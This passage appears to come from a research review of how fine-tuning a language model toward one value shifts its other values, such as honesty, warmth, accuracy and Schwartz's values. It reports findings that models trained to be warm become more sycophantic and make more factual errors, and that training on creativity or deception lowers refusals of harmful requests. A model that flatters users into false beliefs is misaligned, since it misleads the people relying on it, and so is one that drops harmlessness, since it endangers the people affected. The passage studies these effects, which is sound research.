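GPT-4o wrote 12,000 two-option dilemmas for the study, 4,000 per trade-off, set in 20 areas of life such as family, healthcare and the workplace. For each trade-off, 3,200 dilemmas were for training, 400 for tuning and 400 for testing. Agarwal and Choudhury also machine-translated the dilemmas into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese. In an automated check, a Gemini model proposed edits to 4,055 of the dilemmas, including corrected labels.

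The trade-offs may still overlap. In one printed example, a teenager has to decide whether to tell their parents that a younger sibling is lying about homework. The paper labels this as honesty versus autonomy, but in the story the teenager is torn between honesty and being fair, which sounds more like justice. If many dilemmas are like this, an adapter for one trade-off could do well on another because the two sets contain similar conflicts.

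Agarwal and Choudhury trained adapters for Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using both SFT and DPO. Their prompts never name the preferred value, so the tests measure the models' default choices, unlike the tests by Wang and colleagues. Before training, the models mostly picked whichever option came first. After SFT, they chose the trained value in more than 98% of the test dilemmas and in more than 90% of a separate human-written set. DPO did about as well. The human-written set has only 20 dilemmas per trade-off, so a score of 90% is compatible with a true rate of about 70% to 97%.

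Agarwal and Choudhury report each trained adapter's accuracy only on its own trade-off, so their results don't directly show whether training a model to put honesty above justice also makes it put honesty above autonomy. They could test this without further training by running each adapter on the other two test sets.

### Subtracting and adding adapters

The indirect evidence comes from arithmetic on the adapters. Let $\theta_0$ be the original model's weights and $\Delta$ the change that an adapter makes to put honesty above justice. Subtracting the change, to give $\theta_0 - \Delta$, produced garbage, although it might be expected to produce a model that puts justice above honesty. Agarwal and Choudhury's explanation is that the adapter had also taught the model to answer in the required format, and that subtraction reversed this as well.

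They separated the two parts with a pair of adapters trained in opposite directions, such as justice over autonomy and autonomy over justice. When they averaged this pair, the opposite preferences should have largely cancelled and left the part that both adapters needed, $\Delta_{\text{instr}}$. They then removed this part from the honesty adapter and reversed only the remainder:

$$\Delta_{\text{pref}} = \Delta - \frac{\Delta \cdot \Delta_{\text{instr}}}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{instr}} \rVert^2}\,\Delta_{\text{instr}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{reversed}} = \theta_0 + \gamma_1 \Delta_{\text{instr}} - \gamma_2 \Delta_{\text{pref}}$$

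The weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ came from a search over the tuning dilemmas, so the method needs no further training. It does need labelled examples and two extra adapters.

The reversed 3B models kept at least 98% of the accuracy that direct fine-tuning achieved on two of the trade-offs, but on honesty versus justice the figure fell to 85% in Hindi. The 1B models kept at least 93% on justice versus autonomy and at least 80% on the others. Direct fine-tuning was about 98% accurate, so keeping 80% means an accuracy of roughly 78%, and random guessing, which is 50% accurate, would score about 51% on this measure.

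The reversals worked about equally well whichever adapters supplied $\Delta_{\text{instr}}$. Training on one trade-off therefore teaches something useful for another, but this seems to be the ability to read a dilemma and return a valid choice. These small models started out picking the first option, so that ability could easily be mistaken for transfer between values.

The preferences themselves did not combine. Agarwal and Choudhury added the vector for honesty over justice to the one for justice over autonomy, hoping to get a model that puts honesty above autonomy. The resulting model's choices were close to random, even after an extensive search for the right weights. If that search allowed a weight of zero on either vector, as the search for reversals did, then it also covered each vector alone, and neither carried over well to the choice between honesty and autonomy.

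They attribute the failure to the angles between the vectors, which were all above 80°, and describe the vectors as nearly orthogonal. Adding the vectors would work if honesty, justice and autonomy each had their own direction in the weights, $h$, $j$ and $a$, and a preference were the difference between two of them, because $(h - j) + (j - a) = h - a$. If those three directions were perpendicular and equally long, the angle between $h - j$ and $j - a$ would be 120°, since $j$ appears in them with opposite signs. An angle near 90° fits better with each trade-off having its own direction.

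The angles are weaker evidence than the failed combination. Unrelated vectors with millions of entries are almost always close to perpendicular, and two adapters trained on the same trade-off from different random starting points might be too. Agarwal and Choudhury trained their DPO adapters with three random seeds, so they could measure the angle between adapters trained on the same trade-off for comparison.

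A different method, from *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), had more success at combining preferences. It adjusts a model's internal activations without changing its weights. It uses known conflicts to give each value a position in a shared space, then takes the difference between two positions as the direction for a conflict it hasn't fitted. This is similar to the simple model above, except that the positions are estimated from many conflicts together. Across eight conflicts in Qwen2.5-7B, pushing the activations along these directions moved the model's answers by an average of 42.8 points on a judge's scale, compared with 59.0 points for directions fitted to the conflict itself and 3.2 for random directions.

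The composed directions achieved about 73% of the effect of the fitted ones, which suggests that the 7B model represents these values in a partly additive way. They were weaker at predicting how the model would resolve conflicts between two protective values than conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy. The method recombines values from other conflicts, so it hasn't shown that a model can handle a value that is entirely new to it.

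## How much does training one value move dozens of others?

The training experiments so far covered three or four trade-offs each. Liu and colleagues trained models on dozens of values, one at a time, and measured how each run changed the model's handling of 66 values. In Qwen-3-8B trained with DPO, the untrained values moved on average a little over half as far as the trained one, some up and some down. The pattern of rises and falls was nearly the same in four models from two families, but it differed considerably between DPO and SFT.

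### Choosing the values

The 66 values come from a public list of 211 behaviours in Anthropic's constitution. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-luna check whether each behaviour is a coherent trait, whether a reader could recognise it in a single reply, and whether an ordinary model would write a reply showing the opposite if asked. This left 106 behaviours. They then removed seven by hand and merged near-duplicates.

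Each value is defined in 10 to 25 words. One is about leaving out padding, another about preferring outcomes that can be reversed, and a third about giving useful medical information instead of just sending the user to a doctor. Some values are still similar, such as honest feedback on creative work and honest assessments of uncomfortable truths, so transfer between those two is hardly surprising. Others are in tension. For example, one is about using sensible defaults instead of asking needless clarifying questions, and another is about raising concerns and asking questions before starting a task.

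The third check excluded the most serious prohibitions, such as the ban on helping to build biological weapons, because a model asked to demonstrate the opposite behavior would refuse and so provide no usable contrasting example. The results therefore don't cover the rules that a developer would least want to weaken by accident.

### Training one value at a time

The four models were Olmo-3-7B and Olmo-3-32B from the Allen Institute for AI, and Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-30B-A3B from Alibaba. All were base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. A released chat model would already reflect its developer's choices about values.

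For DPO, Liu and colleagues took 334,610 response pairs from six public datasets. Qwen-3.6-27B, a newer Qwen model, judged every pair against each of the 66 values, making about 22 million judgments. In one pair, the user asks whether Darwin or Shakespeare was a music artist. Both answers say neither was, but one adds that Shakespeare's works often involve songs. The judge had to choose the answer that gave the more accurate overall impression, or reply that neither clearly did.

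A pair counted as relevant to a value if the judge's probabilities for the two answers differed by at least 0.5, as with 0.70 and 0.15. About 82% of the pairs were relevant to at least one value. An optimizer then assigned each pair to at most one value, favoring the values where the judge's preference was clearest.

This gave each of 49 values its own set of 4,000 pairs. The other 17 values had no DPO set, so the DPO models were tested on them but not trained on them. Since no pair belongs to two sets, two values can't have similar effects just because their models were trained on the same pairs. A pair chosen for one value may still favor several others.

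The base models also needed to learn to hold a conversation before DPO, so Liu and colleagues ran SFT on 19,748 ordinary examples, many of them mathematics or code. They had already removed any example in which the judge found one of the 66 values.

Each of the 66 values has its own single-value SFT set of 5,000 synthetic examples. For each value, Qwen-3.6-27B generated 100 relevant topics, wrote user messages on each, and answered them under an instruction that made the value its "single highest priority", whatever the user wanted. SFT started directly from the base models. The study did 49 DPO runs and 66 SFT runs on each of four models, producing 460 trained models.

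Most of this training data does not make a trade-off explicit. Wang and colleagues' examples do set risk-taking against risk-aversion, but a rejected answer about Shakespeare only shows less of one value and need not reflect any particular competing value. The competing values appear during testing.

### A forced choice between two values

The test is ConflictScope, which Liu et al. introduced in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*. A model receives the definitions of two values and writes a situation in which an assistant could strongly support one and strongly violate the other, along with one action for each value. Another model then plays the user and writes an opening message, and the trained model replies in its own words. A judge rates on a graded scale which value the reply supports.

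This test includes the gardener in Charlotte who wants a yes or no on pruning roses. One of the two actions is to confidently recommend light pruning and say there's no need to ask a local expert. The trained model sees only the gardener's message, so it can give a mixed answer, which the graded scale allows for.

Qwen-3.6-27B wrote, filtered and judged the scenarios. Liu and colleagues chose it after a comparison on 320 scenarios, in which its dilemmas divided other models more than those written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4.1. The one serious fault was that Qwen broke character in 1,240 of the opening messages, for instance by refusing to draft a misleading memo that the user was supposed to be sharing. The researchers fixed 952 of these by trying again and dropped the other 288. The dropped scenarios probably involved more dubious requests than average.

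After filtering, the test had 11,188 scenarios covering 2,029 of the 2,145 possible pairs of values. That is an average of between five and six scenarios per pair, too few to say much about any one trade-off. But each value appears in about 339 scenarios on average, enough for a fairly steady score.

### Scoring the change

Each cell of the transfer matrix holds $G$, the transfer score from section one. When average adherence to the tested value changes from $a$ to $a'$, $G$ is $(a' - a)/(1 - a)$ for a rise and $(a' - a)/a$ for a fall. A rise from 0.40 to 0.55 gives 0.25, and a fall from 0.40 to 0.30 gives −0.25, so a 15-point rise and a 10-point fall can count as equally large.

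The original ConflictScope score also used the first formula for falls, as did *may research note*, an earlier study of nine constraints. That works badly when a value starts near the maximum, because the formula divides the loss by the small remaining room for improvement. A fall from 0.95 to 0.64 would score −6.2, compared with −0.33 under $G$.

Liu and colleagues scored the DPO runs on Qwen-3-8B in four ways. In the table, "off-target size" is the average distance from zero across all the untrained values.

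| Score | Average on-target effect | Average off-target size | Lowest cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $G$ | 0.33 | 0.18 | −0.79 |
| $G$, with either-or instead of graded ratings | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.92 |
| Original formula | 0.33 | 0.38 | −6.20 |
| Plain difference, $a' - a$ | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.70 |

Under the original formula, training seems to move the untrained values more than the trained one, but a few extreme cells cause most of that difference. The choice of formula hardly changes how the cells rank, since each of the other three scores has a rank correlation of at least 0.96 with $G$.

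### How large are the effects?

Across the eight combinations of model and training method, the average on-target effect ranged from 26% to 42%. A model that had followed a value half the time before training would follow it 63% to 71% of the time afterward. The trained models still often followed the rival value, even though the SFT examples came from a model instructed to always put the trained value first.

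Agarwal and Choudhury's models, by contrast, chose the trained value in more than 98% of test dilemmas, but those dilemmas had the same two-option format and the same two values as the training dilemmas. Liu and colleagues' models had to apply what they learned to free-form requests and to conflicts with dozens of other values, so their lower figure is probably a better guide to what a developer would see in use.

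The off-target figure of 0.18 is the average size of the changes in untrained values, ignoring their direction. If one untrained value scores +0.30 and another −0.30, the average size is 0.30, but the average gain is zero. The figure therefore doesn't show how much of the movement was an improvement.

Even if training had no effect, chance would make the average size of the changes greater than zero. If we treat the 339 scenarios per value as independent either-or results, two measurements of an unchanged model would differ by about 3 percentage points on average. The observed average on the plain scale is 10 points, so sampling error is too small to explain most of the movement.

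Liu and colleagues describe the training as "generally targeted" because the average size of the off-target effects was smaller than the average on-target effect in all eight combinations. For Qwen-3-8B with DPO, though, the off-target average was still about 0.55 times the on-target average. A developer who trains one value at this strength should expect dozens of others to shift, some of them by more than the trained value does.

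The lowest score, −0.79, means that the model lost 79% of its previous adherence to a value it had not been trained against, after a single pass through 4,000 response pairs about something else. If the same cell also has the lowest plain difference, −0.70, adherence fell from about 0.89 to about 0.19, so the model went from almost always acting on that value to rarely doing so.

### What the forced choice does to the numbers

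If the judge places each reply on a single scale between two values, any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. If every value also appears in the same number of scenarios, the signed changes across all 66 values must add up to zero. When the trained value gains 17 points, which is the average, the other 65 must therefore fall by an average of about a quarter of a point. Those 65 values moved by an average of 10 points in either direction, so their total gains and total losses must be almost equal.

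ConflictScope therefore can't detect an all-round improvement or decline. A model that became more honest, kinder and clearer in every reply might get the same scores as before, because it would still favor each value over the others about as often. The scores show how training reorders a model's priorities, and a lower score for one value may be an acceptable trade-off for a higher score for another.

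The forced choice distorts the off-target cells only a little. If the test had only two values, any rise in one would lower the other by the same amount. Here, the trained value and a given tested value meet in only five or six of the tested value's 339 or so scenarios. Even if every one of those replies flipped, the tested value's score would move by less than 2 points. So a change of 10 points has to come mostly from scenarios that don't include the trained value.

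A value's score can still rise only because a competing value weakened. Suppose that training a model to avoid padding also makes it leave out warnings. Values that call for warnings would then lose many of their contests with other values, and the scores of those other values would rise. One of them might be respect for the user's chosen approach, which would score higher even though the model had become no more respectful.

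One way to check is to look at which opposing values a value gained against. A general rise should appear against most of them, while a gain that comes from dropped warnings should appear mainly against values that call for warnings. There are so few scenarios per pair that the opposing values would have to be pooled into groups. Another way is to rate each reply separately on every value, much as Poole and Jahanbakhsh label every answer for all 19 values in their scheme. Two values could then rise together even in a scenario that sets them against each other.

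### Do different models change in the same way?

Liu and colleagues compared the eight transfer matrices using rank correlation, which is 1 when the cells of two matrices rank in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. They left out the on-target cells, since including them would have raised the agreement. The average over all 28 pairs was 0.76, but this combines two very different groups.

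| Matrices compared | Pairs | Average correlation | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same method, same family, different size | 4 | 0.91 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Same method, different family | 8 | 0.91 | 0.87–0.94 |
| DPO against SFT, same model | 4 | 0.65 | 0.60–0.69 |
| DPO against SFT, different models | 12 | 0.65 | 0.58–0.68 |

The choice of model made almost no difference. An Olmo model and a Qwen model trained by the same method gave matrices as similar as those from two Olmo models. Training a single model separately with DPO and SFT gave two matrices that were no more alike than matrices from two different models. These side effects seem to come mostly from the training and the test rather than from features of a particular model.

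The two training methods differ in more than their loss functions. The DPO sets contain answers from existing datasets, while Qwen-3.6-27B wrote all the SFT answers. The prompts also differ, and DPO started from a model that could already hold a conversation. Any of these differences could explain the gap between 0.91 and 0.65. Running DPO on the synthetic prompts, with the answers already written for them as the preferred ones and newly written opposites as the rejected ones, would help separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data.

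The agreement suggests a cheap trial for developers, who could train a 7-billion-parameter model first, see which values it loses, and watch for the same losses in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. The trial would show which side effects to expect, but not how large they will be, since a rank correlation stays the same if every cell in one matrix is halved. We also can't tell from these four models whether the agreement extends to much larger systems, or to models that have already had heavy training on values.

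A high correlation could also come from changes that all the runs share, whichever value each one targets. Suppose that all 49 DPO sets happen to favor direct answers, so that every run raises avoidance of padding and lowers the habit of raising concerns early. The matrices would then agree closely across models even if the choice of target value made no difference. SFT runs also share a change, because each one has to turn a base model into an assistant. If the scores are measured from the base model, part of that change will appear in every row.

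Subtracting each tested value's average over all the runs would remove such common shifts and show how similar the effects of training on particular values are across models. The reported correlations, however, are for the full matrices. Liu and colleagues did normalise the columns when they compared ways of grouping values, and values in the same group still tended to have more similar effects than random grouping would produce. Some of the pattern therefore depends on which value a model was trained on, but the correlation of 0.91 probably overstates how much of the pattern the models share.

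Results varied much more across Wang and colleagues' models. On their value-conflict questions, one-sided SFT raised scores on the untrained side in Llama and lowered them in both Qwen models. But they began with finished chat models of unequal ability and scored how well each followed a side named in the prompt, whereas Liu and colleagues began with base models and scored default choices. Differences in starting skill matter more in Wang and colleagues' kind of test, since a model that can't yet do the task has more to learn from any training.

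*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) provides outside support for the agreement between models. The researchers fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, on answers that were either unsafe or sycophantic on a single topic. They then measured how often the trait appeared on that topic and on others. After a transformation that spreads out rates near 0% and 100%, the relationship between the two rates was roughly linear, and for each pair of topics it was about the same across the five models.

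The line fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth very well for sycophancy (a median $R^2$ of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect prediction) and less well for unsafe advice (0.67). The clearest exception was Olmo-3-7B, which was trained on unsafe advice about extreme sports and transferred much less of the habit to medical questions than the other models did. These experiments test whether one trait spreads across topics, not whether training one value changes another, so they support the general point about models but don't confirm any cell of the matrix.

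Mukherjee and colleagues also found that a lower learning rate or shorter training reduced the spread to other topics, but mainly because the model learned less on the trained topic. If transfer between values works similarly, the off-target effect of 0.18 is not a fixed property of Qwen-3-8B, and gentler training would shrink it along with the on-target effect.

### One model in several roles

Qwen-3.6-27B labelled the response pairs, wrote the SFT answers, wrote and filtered the scenarios, and judged the replies. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Preference Leakage* that using the same model to write training data and judge the results can inflate scores. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each write answers to 30,000 prompts, trained small models on each set of answers, and asked the same three large models to compare the small ones.

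The measure of this bias is how far a judge's rating of its own student exceeds the average of two judges' ratings. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's rating is 20% above it. Between GPT-4o and Gemini, the excess averaged 24% for students built on Mistral-7B and 28% for those built on Qwen-2.5-14B. But it was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias depends on the models involved.

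The judges in those experiments picked the better answer, so a preference for a certain style could easily affect their choices. A ConflictScope judge decides which of two values a reply supports, and a familiar style wouldn't obviously favor either one. A more likely problem is that the SFT answers and the judge share the same interpretation of the values. If Qwen-3.6-27B applies an unusual standard for well-calibrated caveats, the SFT answers will teach that standard and the judge will reward it. On-target effects would then look larger than a human reader would find them.

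The DPO runs are less exposed, since Qwen-3.6-27B only labelled existing answers. Favoritism towards Qwen models doesn't seem to shape the pattern, because the Olmo and Qwen matrices match so well. But the same judge rated the same scenarios for all eight matrices, so any consistent mistakes would appear in all of them and make the models look more alike than they are.

Mukherjee and colleagues also used Qwen-3.6-27B as their judge, and they checked its results on unsafe advice with a second judge based on GPT-4o. Running the same check on the ConflictScope replies would require no new training and could show whether the agreement between models holds with a different judge, though the scenarios would still reflect one model's interpretation of what each value requires.

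## Which values rise together, and which fall?

Warmth and accuracy have the best-supported link of any two named values. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to write more warmly, and the models' error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. Studies of many values at once report that related values, such as justice and fairness, appear together after training. But much of that evidence mixes the effects of training with those of instructions in the prompt, and some of it may be due to chance.

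### Two earlier conflicts

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and noted that these aims can conflict. The same group at Anthropic measured one of these conflicts a year later in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). They trained preference models, which learn from human choices to score answers. A model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the more harmless answer, as did a model trained only on harmlessness at picking the more helpful one. A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right half the time, so this is negative transfer. A likely reason is that a model trained only on helpfulness gives refusals low scores, even when the request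 is dangerous. A single model trained on both kinds of data could score answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

People face a similar conflict between telling the truth and sparing someone's feelings, as when a friend asks about a bad poem. Cognitive scientists model polite speech by assigning weights to informing the listener and to making the listener feel good. In *Inside You Are Many Wolves*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted such a model to the answers of language models, including open models at successive stages of preference training. The weights shifted most early in training, and the choice of base model had a more lasting effect than the feedback data or the training algorithm. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that side effects depended heavily on the training method and hardly on the model. Both findings can be true because Liu and colleagues compared how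 far values moved, while Murthy and colleagues looked at the weights themselves, and models that start with different weights can still move in the same direction.

### Warmth against accuracy

In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style. They told it to show empathy, use informal language and validate the user's feelings. They also told it to preserve all factual details, so the new answers shouldn't have taught a model to accept false claims.

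The researchers used SFT on these answers to train Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o itself. They then asked the models free-text questions with known answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. Before this training, the models' error rates were between 4% and 35%.

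The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief ("I think the answer is London") | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sycophancy explains only part of the damage. The gap was about 7 points when the user gave the model nothing to agree with, and about 4 points wider when the user stated a false belief. The increases of 10 to 30 points in the abstract are higher than the average for any of the four tasks, so they presumably come from particular models or conditions.

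Several controls support the view that warmth caused the errors. The most useful one used the same conversations, with the answers rewritten to be terse and emotionally neutral. Compared with the originals, three models trained on these "cold" answers ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer, so fine-tuning on rewritten chat logs isn't harmful in itself. Warm models wrote shorter answers (734 characters on average, compared with 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.

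The warm models mostly kept their general ability. Their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, barely changed, except that the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Asking for warmth in a system prompt instead of training for it sometimes caused similar errors, but they were smaller and less consistent.

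The controls don't fully address the quality of the rewriting, since the researchers compared only 50 of the warm messages with the originals. If GPT-4o sometimes dropped a correction or a caveat to make an answer kinder, some of the inaccuracy would come from flawed training examples rather than transfer from warmth.

### Fifteen values from the same preference data

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) covered fifteen values, including empathy, honesty, justice, creativity and humor, as well as deception and violence. They used DPO to train eight Llama, OLMo and Mistral models of 8 to 13 billion parameters on one value at a time. Three were base models, and the other five had already had some training as assistants.

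The response pairs came from four public datasets, including one from Anthropic's 2022 work on helpfulness and harmlessness. A Mistral model listed the values that each answer expressed. If exactly one answer in a pair expressed honesty, the pair went into the honesty set, and Arora and colleagues marked that answer as preferred even if the original raters had rejected it. This reversed the raters' choice in 55% of the honesty pairs and 53% of the empathy pairs, so differences in general quality between the preferred answers and the others should roughly cancel out.

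The labels were less reliable for some values than for others. Human annotators confirmed the intended value in 77% of the sampled answers on average, but in only 38% of those for empathy. The sets also varied in size, from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy.

For the main test, the trained models wrote 6,360 pieces about 212 political issues, and the Mistral model again listed the values in each. A piece can express any number of values, so one value can rise without another falling, unlike in Liu and colleagues' forced-choice test. The table shows the percentage of pieces that expressed the target value, averaged over all fifteen values.

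| Model | Original | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2, base | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 |
| OLMo-2, Instruct | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo, base | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo, Instruct | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

In the Instruct models, nearly all of the increase came from a system prompt telling the model to express the value, and training alone did very little. This limits what we can learn about training from the study, because the side-effect results compare models that had both the training and the instruction with models that had neither. The base models are better evidence. They didn't follow the instruction until they were trained, so training must have contributed to whatever changed.

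Related values appeared together. Models trained towards justice often expressed fairness and equality too, creativity appeared with innovation, honesty with transparency and respect, and empathy with understanding. But several of these are near-synonyms, and the labeller chose its own words. A paragraph about treating people fairly can be labelled both "justice" and "fairness" even if the model changed only on the value it was trained on.

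The contrasting values are harder to interpret. After training on deception, the models with earlier assistant training most often expressed transparency, accountability and understanding. After training on violence, they most often expressed respect. Arora and colleagues suggest that the earlier safety training took precedence. These lists rank values by how common they were after training, without subtracting how common they were before, so they don't show that training on deception makes a model more transparent. "Understanding" is in the top five for 11 of the 15 targets, which probably reflects how assistants write about politics whatever their training.

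Training for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy raised the refusal rate on 500 harmful requests relative to the original models, while training for deception or violence lowered it. Training for creativity lowered it even more. A plausible explanation is that the creative answer to a harmful training prompt is usually the one that attempts the task, so rewarding creativity rewards compliance. An instruction to be creative might also lower the refusal rate by itself.

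Targeting any of the fifteen values, even violence, made the models express more empathy, validate the user more and express less desire. These effects were measured with AnthroBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit human-like language, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge. Some effects were specific to one value. For example, Mistral-Nemo Instruct made more claims to have a physical body when its target was humor.

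Arora and colleagues describe the models as more sycophantic because of the higher validation scores. In AnthroBench, validation means affirming the user's opinions, feelings and experiences as legitimate. A model can validate a user and still correct a factual mistake, so the scores don't show the kind of sycophancy that Ibrahim and colleagues measured.

An effect that appears for all fifteen targets probably depends little on any particular target. It could come from the preference data in general, from DPO, or from having a system prompt at all. Training on randomly chosen pairs, and testing with a system prompt that names no value, would show how much of the increase remains.

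### Do the movements follow Schwartz's circle?

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that people's values form a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. In order, the ten values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Security and conformity are neighbors because both favor stability. Stimulation, the desire for novelty and excitement, is roughly opposite them. In the example of the accountant with the start-up offer, stimulation and self-direction would favor accepting, and security would favor staying. If language models share this structure, training one to value security more should also make it value conformity more and stimulation less.

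Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, tested this with 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries. Schwartz's ten values divide into 56 narrower ones, and for each narrow value, every scene had one action that supports it and one that violates it. The model rated each action on a five-point scale. The researchers converted each rating to a number from −1 to 1, reversed the sign if the action violates the value, and averaged the results into a score for each of the ten values.

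Their measure of side effects per unit of on-target gain is

$$\tilde{\delta}_v(w) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_s[\delta_s(w)]}{|\text{Gain}(v)|}$$

Here $v$ is the trained value and $w$ is another value. $\delta_s(w)$ is the change in the score for $w$ in scene $s$, $\mathbb{E}_s$ averages over scenes, and $\text{Gain}(v)$ is the average change in the score for $v$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises security from 0.20 to 0.40, raises conformity from 0.10 to 0.16 and lowers stimulation from 0.30 to 0.18. The gain is 0.20, so the ratio is $0.06/0.20 = 0.3$ for conformity and $-0.12/0.20 = -0.6$ for stimulation. Stimulation fell 0.6 points for each point that security gained, which is the pattern the circle predicts.

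The ratio becomes unstable when the gain is small. Chen and Shen trained only one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When they used SFT to make it value power less, the gain at the last checkpoint was −0.008, so a shift of just 0.04 in another value would give a ratio of 5. Training for security backfired under both SFT and DPO, with average gains of −0.12 and −0.15. The study's tables don't report the ratio for any value.

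What the tables report is the "tax" itself, which is a different quantity:

$$\text{VAT}(u) = \sqrt{\sum_{w} R_{uw}^2}$$

$R_{uw}$ is the rank correlation, across scenes, between the change in value $u$ and the change in value $w$. Its formula doesn't include the on-target gain. $R_{uw}$ measures whether two values rise and fall together across scenes, which they can do even if neither changes on average. For example, if security and conformity both rise by 0.5 in half of the scenes and both fall by 0.5 in the other half, their average changes are zero but their correlation is 1.

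A system-wide score combines all of these correlations. For most of the results, Chen and Shen steered four models by putting two, four or eight examples in the prompt. The score for the main steering targets was always between 0.09 and 0.15 and had little to do with how well the steering worked. For example, steering Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite away from hedonism gave a gain of 0.83 and a score of 0.13, while doing the same to GPT-4o-mini gave a gain of 0.02 and a score of 0.14.

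Scores this low may be mostly due to chance. The printed formula for the system-wide score would give at least 1, because every value correlates perfectly with itself. The published numbers make sense if Chen and Shen left out those self-correlations and divided by 10 (the number of values) instead of by its square root. In that case, a score of 0.12 means a typical correlation between two values is about 0.13. The test set has about 80 scenes, and if each scene counts as one sample, unrelated changes would typically give correlations of about 0.11.

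Another of their measures, the Gini coefficient, supports the same conclusion. It shows how unevenly the tax falls on the ten values, with 0 meaning that they share it equally. Random correlations would give a coefficient of about 0.12, which is also the average of the 48 results in the main prompting table. Chen and Shen checked that the scores stay stable when they resample the scenes, but random noise would also be about the same size in every resample. A better check would be to shuffle the scenes separately for each value and measure how far the real scores exceed the shuffled ones.

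Chen and Shen conclude that their measure recovers Schwartz's circle. Their main evidence is that the values with the highest tax tend to be neighbors on it, with conformity, tradition and security often at the top. That is suggestive, but three values picked at random from a circle of ten would all be neighbors one time in twelve. The researchers also note that strong links often connect distant parts of the circle, and that some links are positive and others negative. Links between opposite values would support the theory if negative and contradict it if positive. Checking whether the correlations fall steadily from neighboring pairs to opposite pairs would test the theory directly. Without such a test, the circle is a reasonable guess about how models' values move, but the evidence for it is weak.

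### Comparing the studies

Arora and colleagues' value training hardly changed MMLU or GSM8K scores, and Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth training also left them almost unchanged in most models. The two studies therefore disagree less than Arora and colleagues suggest when they contrast their accuracy results with those of Ibrahim and colleagues. Ibrahim and colleagues found errors in free-text answers to factual questions, and these errors increased when the user was sad or mistaken. Arora and colleagues didn't test those conditions.

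Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to data, because they trained on existing answers while the warm models learned from synthetic rewrites. The cold models weaken this explanation, because they also learned from rewritten answers but did no worse than the original models overall. The strength of the training is a more likely cause. Ibrahim and colleagues made all five of their models measurably warmer, whereas Arora and colleagues' training, without the instruction, moved Instruct models only from about 3% to about 4% on the target value. A change that small would probably have small side effects too.

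Differences in the training data better explain the results on refusals. Empathy raised refusals in Arora and colleagues' study, while warmth left them unchanged in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. Arora and colleagues used two datasets built partly to teach harmlessness, so an empathetic answer in their data may often be one that declines a dangerous request. Ibrahim and colleagues included refusals in their training conversations, in equal proportion to other types of request, so that the models would not unlearn them.

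Together, the two studies raise the possibility that training a model on almost any pleasant trait makes it more validating, and that more validating models make more mistakes. Nobody has tested both steps together. Researchers could do this by giving Ibrahim and colleagues' false-belief questions to the fifteen sets of models that Arora and colleagues trained.

The choice of values can also hide a conflict. Schwartz's benevolence includes being honest, helpful, loyal and a true friend. If a model became more loyal but less honest, its benevolence score could stay the same, and Chen and Shen's ten-value results would then not show the trade-off that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

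## How far does the effect reach beyond the trained choices?

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of choices can change how a model answers questions on quite different subjects. In one experiment, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 200 questions and answers about economics moved its answers on criminal justice and the environment to the left or right, depending on the slant of the economics answers. But how far the effect spreads is hard to predict. Some models that learned to rate a value much lower in surveys still judged real people's dilemmas almost as they had before.

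### The same value in a new setting

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested the same value in a different setting in *Survey-to-Behavior*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Falcon3-7B on survey questions that ask how strongly a statement motivates the model's actions, on a scale from 1 to 6. The statements cover 20 values, such as dependability, which includes keeping promises to friends. Each run lowered the ratings for one value and kept the model's original ratings for the other 19.

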